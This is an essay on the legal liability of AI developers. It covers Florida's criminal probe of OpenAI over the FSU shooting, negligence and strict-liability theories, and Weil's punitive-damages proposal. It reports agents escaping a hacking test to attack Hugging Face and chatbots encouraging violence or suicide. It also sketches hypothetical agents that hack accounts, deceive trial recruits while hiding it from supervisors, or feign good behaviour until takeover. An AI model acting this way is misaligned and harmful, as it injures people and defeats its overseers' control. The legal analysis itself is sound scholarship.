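American prosecutors have tried to convict a manufacturer of recklessness over a dangerous product before. In August 1978 a van ran into the back of a Ford Pinto in Indiana. The car caught fire and the three teenagers in it died. The prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that the company knew the fuel tank's position was dangerous and had not warned owners in time. Ford said the Pinto was as safe as similar small cars and that it had been doing what it could to recall Pintos. The jury acquitted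 the company in March 1980.

The trial showed that a company could face a homicide charge over the design of a lawful product, but also that a comparison with competitors can be useful to the defence. The Indiana prosecutor could also cite three deaths, whereas someone charging an AI developer with endangering the public would have none to cite.

Executives are usually harder to convict, because they must have taken part in the crime or been personally to blame for letting it happen. Food and drug law is an exception. In the early 1970s federal inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and wrote to its president, John Park. When they returned, the problem remained. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him anyway, and he was fined a total of $250. The Supreme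 Court upheld the conviction in 1975 because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had failed to do so.

Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park was aware of the contamination, because Congress had written the food law without that requirement. Reckless endangerment does require awareness, so an AI executive could not be guilty of it merely by being in charge.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

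Uthmeier's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns deaths that have already happened. Prosecutors have accused Phoenix Ikner of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), Ikner had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

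Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation in April 2026, saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). He relied on a Florida law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. His prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its rules for cooperating with the police, and a list of its senior managers. They later extended the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after learning that the suspect had also used ChatGPT.

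OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The company has also asked a federal court to dismiss a civil suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

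That argument may be even more effective against a criminal charge. An accomplice normally has to intend to help, and the law does not treat a chatbot as having intentions. Florida would probably need to find somebody at OpenAI who knew enough to share the blame. In an English case, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app about his plan, and it had encouraged him. The judge found that this was part of the reason for his crime but, as Krook notes, did not consider whether the company behind the app was liable.

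On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a new law that might make such cases easier. It would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including companies with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings. He acknowledged that nobody can jail a company, so the penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring, and Florida could suspend the company's business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Florida's legislators cannot consider a bill until March 2027 unless they hold a special session.

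The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that Uthmeier's office had not specified the most important detail, which is what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty. If prosecutors had to prove that executives knew what a chatbot was doing, the new law might add little to existing law. Without that requirement, a company could be guilty because one of its hundreds of millions of users got around its safeguards.

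Both the investigation and the proposal depend on a crime that has already taken place, so they are very different from charging a company over a future catastrophe. Warnings about extinction are of little use in either, because they do not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of a particular user's plans. Stan reported that Uthmeier relied on the company's warnings in his civil motion for an injunction instead. That motion does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

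### Proposals to punish developers without proof of fault

Krook wants legislators to create new crimes for developers. He worked through five scenarios in which an AI agent organises a crime, partly by hiring people online who may not know what they are helping with. For each, he asked separately whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper would be guilty. Only one of the 20 answers was a clear yes, for a user who had set out to commit a crime. Ten depended on what the person or company had known, intended or neglected, and in the other nine he found no liability.

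Krook's proposals for developers include strict liability offences for cases where an AI agent creates "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to a whole society, its economy or its infrastructure. He compares this to pollution law, under which a chemical company can be guilty because its waste got into a river, however hard it tried to prevent the leak. Depending on how the offence is worded, an escape like the one in July might be enough for a conviction even if the agents hurt nobody.

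Such an offence would avoid most of the difficulties with reckless endangerment. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone was aware of the danger, so the executives' warnings would be unnecessary at trial. The warnings would matter earlier, as a reason for legislators to pass the law.

The usual objection is that it is unfair to convict someone who did nothing wrong. Krook himself points out that after two decades of research people can still talk AI systems out of their safeguards, so a developer might be guilty of failing to do something nobody knows how to do. A supporter could answer that a company in that position should not release the system. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, object to strict liability for AI more generally. They think it is too punitive, discourages innovation and avoids the question of fault. They would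 prefer a fund, paid for at least partly by the industry, to compensate victims who have little chance of winning in court. But a fund would not deter a company from risking a disaster that left nobody to compensate.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code reduces strict liability offences to "violations", which can lead to a fine but not to prison. Legislators could adopt a similar compromise for AI developers, with fines for any dangerous escape and prison only for executives whom a jury finds reckless.

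## The view that ordinary negligence and product liability law is enough

Anyone injured by an AI system can already sue its developer for negligence in any American state. Tort law applies to new technologies by default, because everybody has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung pointed out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a developer owes this duty to everyone its work foreseeably puts at risk. The duty therefore protects a hospital patient who has never used a chatbot as much as it protects a paying customer.

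The fullest defence of this approach is Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Most legal scholars who have written about AI want stricter rules than negligence. Many of them had self-driving cars or medical devices in mind, and Ramakrishnan thinks their proposals fit general-purpose models badly. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft would have good reason to make its model a worse teacher, even if nearly all its users were honest. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence also covers harm where nobody has sold a product, such as harm from a model that a company uses only internally or that thieves steal.

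Both articles claim that courts can handle most of the injuries AI causes by adapting existing law. But neither treats lawsuits as sufficient protection against a catastrophe, and both also call for regulation.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the test for carelessness as a formula in a case over who should pay for a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk. A defendant who did not take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution would have reduced the probability of the accident.

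Suppose that closer monitoring of a developer's agents would cut the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 2% to 1%. The monitoring would save $100 million on average (1% of $10 billion). If it costs $30 million, a developer that skips it is negligent. If it costs $300 million, skipping it is reasonable, and victims of an attack would recover nothing for negligence.

Jurors seldom do sums like these, because judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the arithmetic shows why talk of extinction is awkward for a developer. American regulators typically value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Even at $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times annual world economic output.

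| Disaster | Loss | Cut in its probability | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | $10 billion | One in 100 | $100 million |
| Pandemic that kills a million people | $10 trillion | One in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| Human extinction | $80 quadrillion | One in a million | $80 billion |
| Human extinction | $80 quadrillion | One in a billion | $80 million |

A precaution that removes a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth $80 million on these figures. An executive who has put the chance of disaster at 25% would struggle to argue that a safety test is too expensive. Taken literally, the negligence cost-benefit test would require almost any precaution, including not building the model at all.

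Courts are unlikely to take it that far. Nobody can tell whether a given safety measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, and the difference changes the result a thousandfold. If AI would otherwise have cured diseases that kill millions of people, the burden of stopping development would also be enormous, and a jury would have to compare two guesses.

Another rule makes the risk of extinction irrelevant in most cases, because defendants are generally liable only for the kind of harm that made their conduct careless. A developer that skipped a test of whether its chatbot could help someone make biological weapons would not be liable on that basis for the chatbot's bad medical advice. But if a patient died because a developer's AI agents escaped and broke into a hospital's computers, the risk of losing control of AI would support the family's claim, since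 better containment would have guarded against both dangers.

Even then, the family has to name something the developer should have done. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a libel suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent for releasing a system it knew could make mistakes. The judge said that this would be strict liability, and that Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. A plaintiff who offers only Altman's warnings about the end of the world would probably lose for the same reason. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest precautions a plaintiff could name, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, adding safeguards against misuse, and protecting the model from theft.

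### Industry custom and safety standards

Courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do, so if all AI developers test too little, each could argue that its testing is normal.

The standard reply is a 1932 case, also decided by Hand. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs were already at sea when the forecasts went out, and their crews would have taken shelter on the way if they had heard them. But the tugs had no working radio receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw the same lesson for AI: American courts ask what was reasonable, and a radio was cheap compared with the cargo.

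The tugboat case helps a plaintiff most when the company could have bought or built a suitable precaution, such as a more secure sandbox or an alarm that goes off when agents reach the internet. It helps less with superintelligence, because Hubinger complained that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it. A jury cannot blame a company for leaving out a device that nobody has invented, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the reasonable precaution was to wait.

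Proving that an entire industry is careless also takes expert witnesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that many leading researchers work for the developers or have close friends who do. Some scholars want courts to hold AI developers to a professional standard, as they do doctors. That could make industry-wide carelessness even harder to prove, because in malpractice cases the profession's own custom usually sets the standard.

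If a developer departs from industry custom by skipping a safety test its rivals run, a court will treat the omission as strong evidence of carelessness. Departing from a written standard can have the same effect, even if the standard is voluntary. Kierans and colleagues argue that the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, may already carry legal weight. A developer that follows a standard can still lose, since a jury can decide that reasonable care required more.

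Violating a statute is even stronger evidence of carelessness. If the legislature passed the law to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered, many courts treat the violation as proof of carelessness, or something close to it. Four of eight ChatGPT cases described in a court motion relied on this theory, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Someone suing over a catastrophe would have fewer statutes to cite. Computer crime laws are the obvious ones after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but legislators wrote them for people who break in on purpose.

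### Criminals, altered models and agents acting alone

After identifying a precaution that the defendant failed to take, a plaintiff must show that it would have prevented the injury, which can be difficult with AI. If a criminal steals someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that the criminal used a model, let alone whose model it was.

When a criminal deliberately misuses a model, the developer will say that the criminal caused the harm. Most courts now accept this defense only if the crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that the industry's own warnings about misuse will tend to make it foreseeable. Specific warnings are stronger evidence of this than general ones. For example, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, as Ramakrishnan records. The company would now struggle to argue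 that a biological attack planned with that model was unforeseeable.

However, even when the harm was foreseeable, a judge can dismiss a case by ruling that the defendant had no duty to prevent it. Car dealers know that some customers will drive badly, but courts have held that dealers need not check whether a buyer has a valid licence. Courts in different states have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings. By contrast, Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate.

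A developer that runs its model on its own servers has more control over how customers use it than a gun manufacturer has over how customers use its guns. The developer can monitor requests, refuse dangerous ones and close accounts, whereas the manufacturer cannot stop a customer from firing a gun. This makes it more reasonable to expect the developer to take precautions after the sale as well as before it.

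The developer gives up this control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and change how it behaves. Ramakrishnan describes a university that obtains a developer's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university should pay if a patient is then misdiagnosed, unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness.

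The case is harder when a criminal trains away a model's safeguards, because the developer can foresee that someone will try this. The plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have tested the model without its safeguards and kept the weights private if the results were alarming. The developer could answer that open models help independent safety researchers and keep a few companies from controlling AI. It could also say that the criminal would have used another open model, an argument that gets stronger as others release comparable models.

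The computer scientist Andrew Ng would go further and exempt developers of general-purpose models, leaving only the makers of particular applications liable. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty to guard against misuse so that developers can buy insurance and keep offering useful models.

If an AI agent causes harm without being told to, there may be no criminal to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a user who tells an agent to make money and an agent that then hacks into bank accounts to do it. The developer might argue that the agent acted on its own, but a 2025 California statute bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence.

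In May 2024 they also published a hypothetical case in which researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Just over two years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. A plaintiff could therefore show that lawyers had described this sort of accident, and who might have to pay for it, well before it happened.

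### The *Garcia* ruling on products and speech

Product liability could let some injured people win without proving carelessness, but only if a court accepts that an AI system is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. Two years later, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court had clearly settled the matter.

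A federal court in Florida had already faced this issue. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play invented characters on the company's app, Character.AI. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the app.

The defendants relied on the First Amendment. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* explains that they argued the chatbot's output was protected speech and also claimed to be defending their users' rights. Garcia replied that this would extend a protection meant for human expression to a machine, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

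On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reported. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed Garcia's negligence claim to proceed.

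The decision helps later plaintiffs less than it might seem to. Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges are free to disagree. No appeals court will review the decision, because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar suits (see Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*).

Ramakrishnan thinks the argument for calling AI a product is weaker than the court assumed. Product liability law focuses on finished goods and the people who buy them. OpenAI had not sold anyone the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face, so product law might not have covered them. An ordinary negligence claim would not have that problem.

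### The suits over the Florida State University shooting

The civil cases over the shooting at Florida State University may show how far a developer is liable for someone else's crime. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the attack, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. Two people wounded in the shooting sued in July. Reese Gourley, another survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

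Joshi's complaint says ChatGPT should have had a precaution, a way to let someone know that the police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Joshi also calls ChatGPT defectively designed and seeks punitive damages as well as compensation, according to Claims Journal (2026).

The complaint also argues that OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit on the premise that AI models needed strong guardrails to stop them from threatening humanity, and that the nonprofit then put profit and user engagement first, CyberScoop reported. This is some evidence that OpenAI considered guardrails necessary, but it does little to show that the company could have foreseen a particular student shooting people, which is a much more ordinary danger than the one its founders had in mind.

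In September, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody. In October, it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also relied on the First Amendment. Joshi replied that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

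OpenAI's best argument seems to be the one about duty. American courts rarely hold people liable for failing to report someone else's plans. The best-known exception applies to a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable victim, and a Florida appeal court refused to adopt even that exception in 1991. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI's system answered the questions, so the company did more than fail to report a plan.

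The argument about factual information depends on which precaution the court considers. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) contends that Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere. If so, refusing to answer him might have changed nothing. But alerting the police could have stopped him wherever he got his information, so Joshi avoids much of this difficulty by choosing that precaution.

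Reporting dangerous conversations to the police requires somebody to decide which ones look dangerous. Reason's article points out that a student who is afraid of school shootings might also ask what would happen after one. Joshi answers that the questions were alarming when taken together. False alarms count as part of the burden in Hand's formula. If a system with 500 million users wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them each week, it would report 5,000 innocent people to the police weekly.

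News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling on OpenAI's motions. A newer case may test the company's defence more severely. In November a plaintiff alleged that ChatGPT had given a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband and getting away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If that is true, OpenAI would have difficulty describing the answer as publicly available facts.

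Many other suits concern users who harmed themselves. A San Francisco court is handling twelve of them together, in which the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). One of the suits concerns Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that he had been suicidal for years before he used it and that it told him more than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

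In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself continue its suit against OpenAI. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* shows that the victory was limited, because the judge decided only that a related state case was no reason to delay the federal one.

OpenAI's exposure is growing. Eight state attorneys general sued it on a single day in October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints around the same time. But the law develops only when judges decide cases, and most tort claims settle first, as Garcia's did.

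### Two proposals for extending negligence

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways to deal with AI. The first concerns harm without physical injury. If a company's human employee cheated a customer out of their savings, the customer could sue for fraud. If the company's AI sales agent did the same, the customer might get nothing even if the developer had been careless, because software cannot legally commit fraud and negligence law seldom compensates people who have lost only money. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot talks to them sexually could face the same problem.

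Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This could matter to a company like Hugging Face, whose losses from the July attack were probably staff time and repair costs. A court might regard those losses as purely financial, but a person who broke into the company's servers would plainly have committed a crime.

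Ramakrishnan also proposes a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine, which would make carelessness easier to prove. Outsiders seldom know how a developer trained its model, and finding out through a lawsuit is slow and expensive. The doctrine would let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing only that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by urging a child to commit suicide. Courts already allow something similar when an accident is the kind that usually results from carelessness. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain how the warehouse staff had let it fall.

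The jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove it. Courts would also need to define a malfunction, and Ramakrishnan offers several possible tests:

- The behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it.
- It violates society's clear expectations about safety.
- It goes against what the developer intended, or should have intended.

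The attack on Hugging Face would count under any of these, but ChatGPT's answers about when a campus is busy probably would not. The doctrine might therefore do little to help the families in Florida.

A model's malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel is. Barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them carefully, but even careful developers cannot yet stop their models from misbehaving. If juries inferred carelessness from every malfunction anyway, the result would be close to liability without fault, which Ramakrishnan wants to avoid.

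Neither proposal would make lawsuits an adequate defence against catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that the fear of being sued will deter developers that correctly see the danger, but not those that wrongly think their models are safe.

Negligence law can also discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that studies how its models might kill people, and publishes the results, gives future plaintiffs evidence that it foresaw the harm. A developer that never looks creates less of this evidence, although a court can still ask what it should have known. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because the public relies on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check that they are looking properly. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require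 companies to investigate and record the risks, and let them use those records in court as evidence of care.

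## The view that developers should pay for harm regardless of fault

Strict liability would give developers less reason to avoid looking for danger, because a developer that must pay for any harm its systems cause gains nothing by staying ignorant and could save money by finding a fault early. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest case for applying it to frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he replied to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see lawsuits as a supplement to regulation. Weil would make liability the main tool and use regulation to fill the gaps.

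Weil thinks negligence law examines too few of a developer's decisions. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have built a narrower system or waited six months for better tools to inspect the one it had. Under strict liability, the developer pays for an accident without anyone having to prove that waiting was the reasonable choice. It therefore has a reason to consider every precaution, including those a court would not think of.

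Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent new precautions. A developer can avoid liability for negligence by taking well-established precautions, but Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. Weil replies that if a model does more good than harm, its developer and customers can afford to compensate the victims, partly through higher prices. AI may also benefit people who never pay for it, which gives developers too little reward for building it. Weil would correct this with grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of leaving the victims to bear the cost. But officials would then have to decide which kinds of AI deserve a subsidy, and Weil doubts that they understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

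### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already impose strict liability on people who carry out "abnormally dangerous" activities. The rule goes back to an 1868 English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. American courts have since applied similar rules to blasting and keeping wild animals.

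The American Law Institute has written two versions of the test for liability without fault. The newer one, which Weil quotes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, requires that the activity be uncommon and create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The older version, from 1977, lists six factors for a judge to weigh together, and courts in California and many other states still use it.

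| Factor | Argument for strict liability | Developer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents have already escaped and attacked other companies | Those agents injured nobody |
| The harm could be great | Executives have warned of millions of deaths, or extinction | The warnings concern future systems |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe | Better sandboxes and monitoring prevent most accidents |
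| The activity is uncommon | Few companies can afford to train a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of people use one |
| The activity does not suit its location | AI can do damage far from where it runs | A data centre is the normal place for it |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Everyone could die | AI could cure diseases |

Plaintiffs who do not have to prove fault can still use developers' own statements to persuade a judge that the activity is dangerous. The most useful statements are therefore those about how far care can reduce the danger. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is more relevant than Amodei's figure of 25%, which does not show how much of the danger a careful company could remove. A 2024 letter from Anthropic to California legislators, quoted by Weil, is also more relevant because it called AI safety "a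 nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research".

A developer could argue against strict liability by citing a 1990 case about a railway tank car that leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. The same may be true of the attack on Hugging Face, which California's attorney general blames on a flawed test environment and poor oversight. The case for strict liability weakens to the extent that this explanation is convincing.

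Showing that an activity is not in common usage is also harder for the plaintiff than it looks. Weil argues that training a frontier model cannot be common because it takes so much computing power. But the American Law Institute's commentary on the newer test treats supplying electricity as common, even if only one company in a town does it, because the wires run to nearly every building. ChatGPT, which people use at home and at work, looks more like electricity than dynamite. A plaintiff could avoid this problem by suing over something the public does not use, such as testing experimental agents with their safeguards removed.

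Even if a judge accepted Weil's argument, the rule would cover only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In a 1954 case from Washington state, blasting frightened the mother mink on a fur farm so much that they killed their young. The farmer lost the strict liability claim because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying rocks and shock waves, not its effect on mink. A chatbot's bad tax advice would probably fall outside the rule too. The newer test also requires physical harm, which might exclude a cyberattack whose only harm was lost staff time.

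Weil accepts that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation". He thinks judges should do so if they are persuaded that AI could cause extinction, but he does not expect them to reach that result by applying existing law mechanically.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem. If an accident would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the owners have no financial reason to care whether the accident kills a million people or a hundred million.

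Weil's solution is to make the company pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked. In his example, an AI system recruiting patients for a trial of a dangerous drug struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each of them $100,000 in losses. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

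If each life is valued at $10 million, even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. But the company pays only if a smaller accident happens and somebody sues. If the chance of that is 1%, an $80 billion award would cost the company only $800 million on average, a hundredth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $8 trillion for the company's expected payment to equal the expected harm.

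| Chance of the smaller accident | Award needed | Compared with a company worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | One twenty-fifth |
| 10% | $800 billion | Two fifths |
| 1% | $8 trillion | Four times as much |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | Forty times as much |

Weil omits this last step in the drug trial example, dividing the $2 billion among the patients without accounting for how likely their injuries were. The total is therefore right only if the accident was certain to happen.

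His general formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can include the missing step. A plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA):

- N is the average cost of the uninsurable harm that the company risked, here $80 billion.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct.
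- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. EA is the average of this for all the compensable injuries.

Suppose the accident causes $10 million in injuries and had a 1% chance of happening. The expected harm, CT, is then $100,000. If we treat all the victims as one plaintiff and assume that their injuries are typical (so that EP ÷ EA is 1), the formula multiplies $80 billion by 100 and gives an award of $8 trillion. However, Weil also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system "has actually done". That would make CT $10 million and reduce the award to $80 billion.

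The larger figure fits his purpose better because he wants companies to expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause. It also addresses a loophole in which a company prevents the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. If the award rises as small accidents become rarer, the company saves nothing on punitive damages unless it eliminates small accidents completely.

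American courts would also have to change how they value a death. They mostly compensate relatives for what they have lost, not the dead person for losing their life, and an extinction would leave no relatives. Weil considers changing this rule in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the paper that introduced his proposal.

To set the award, the jury would have to estimate the risk from one system based on what its developer knew or should have known when training or releasing it. An internal test showing that the model hid its goals would therefore count for more than an executive's public warning. This brings back some of the disincentive to investigate that strict liability was supposed to remove.

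### Objections to an $8 trillion award

No AI company could pay $8 trillion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, and had already committed about $800 billion to computing. Beinsure's *Anthropic IPO filing reveals $16.3 bn revenue* (2026) put the potential value of its share listing at $2 trillion. The award would thus face the judgment-proof problem it was meant to solve.

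The threat could still make a company more careful. A 1% chance of losing a $2 trillion company costs its owners $20 billion on average, whereas a 1% chance of paying the injured people $10 million costs them $100,000. But the deterrent stops growing once the award exceeds the company's value. If the chance of a smaller accident is 1%, any extinction risk above one in four million would produce an award larger than $2 trillion, so the owners would stand to lose no more at a risk of one in a thousand than at one in four million.

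Weil acknowledges this limit. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most a company can insure against. The $8 trillion example already assumes 10,000 near misses for every extinction. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said the largest insurance policies seemed to stop at around $10 billion. With cover of that size, developers would bear the full cost only if there were eight million near misses for every extinction. So his proposal is more realistic for disasters that kill thousands of people than for the end of humanity.

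An AI system clever enough to take over might behave well until it could succeed, so there might be no near misses beforehand. Weil replies that some dangerous systems will be short-sighted or will try too early, and that companies only have to expect such accidents for the threat of liability to work. If near misses turn out to be rare, he accepts that governments may have to approve models before release, as they do drugs.

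The US Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. Weil's drug trial award is 200 times the patients' losses, and $8 trillion is 800,000 times a loss of $10 million. In 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Nearly all of the $8 trillion would be for endangering such people.

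Weil's best precedent is a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award in a dispute over oil and gas rights, although the actual loss was $19,000. The justices considered the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. But the scheme was deliberate, and most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar. Weil wants to drop that requirement. The well-known law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should depend on how likely a wrongdoer is to escape paying, and courts have largely ignored them. Weil told Filan not to expect judges to be more receptive to his own proposal. He thinks a statute is more likely to work, partly because it would give companies fair notice of what they might owe.

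A statute could also specify who gets the money. If 100 patients shared $8 trillion, each would receive $80 billion, so Weil suggests putting part of any award into a fund for AI safety.

Jurors would also have to choose the probability of extinction, and choosing one in a billion instead of one in a million would cut the award from $8 trillion to $8 billion. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) predicted that estimates would vary so much that companies might find good lawyers a less risky investment than safety measures.

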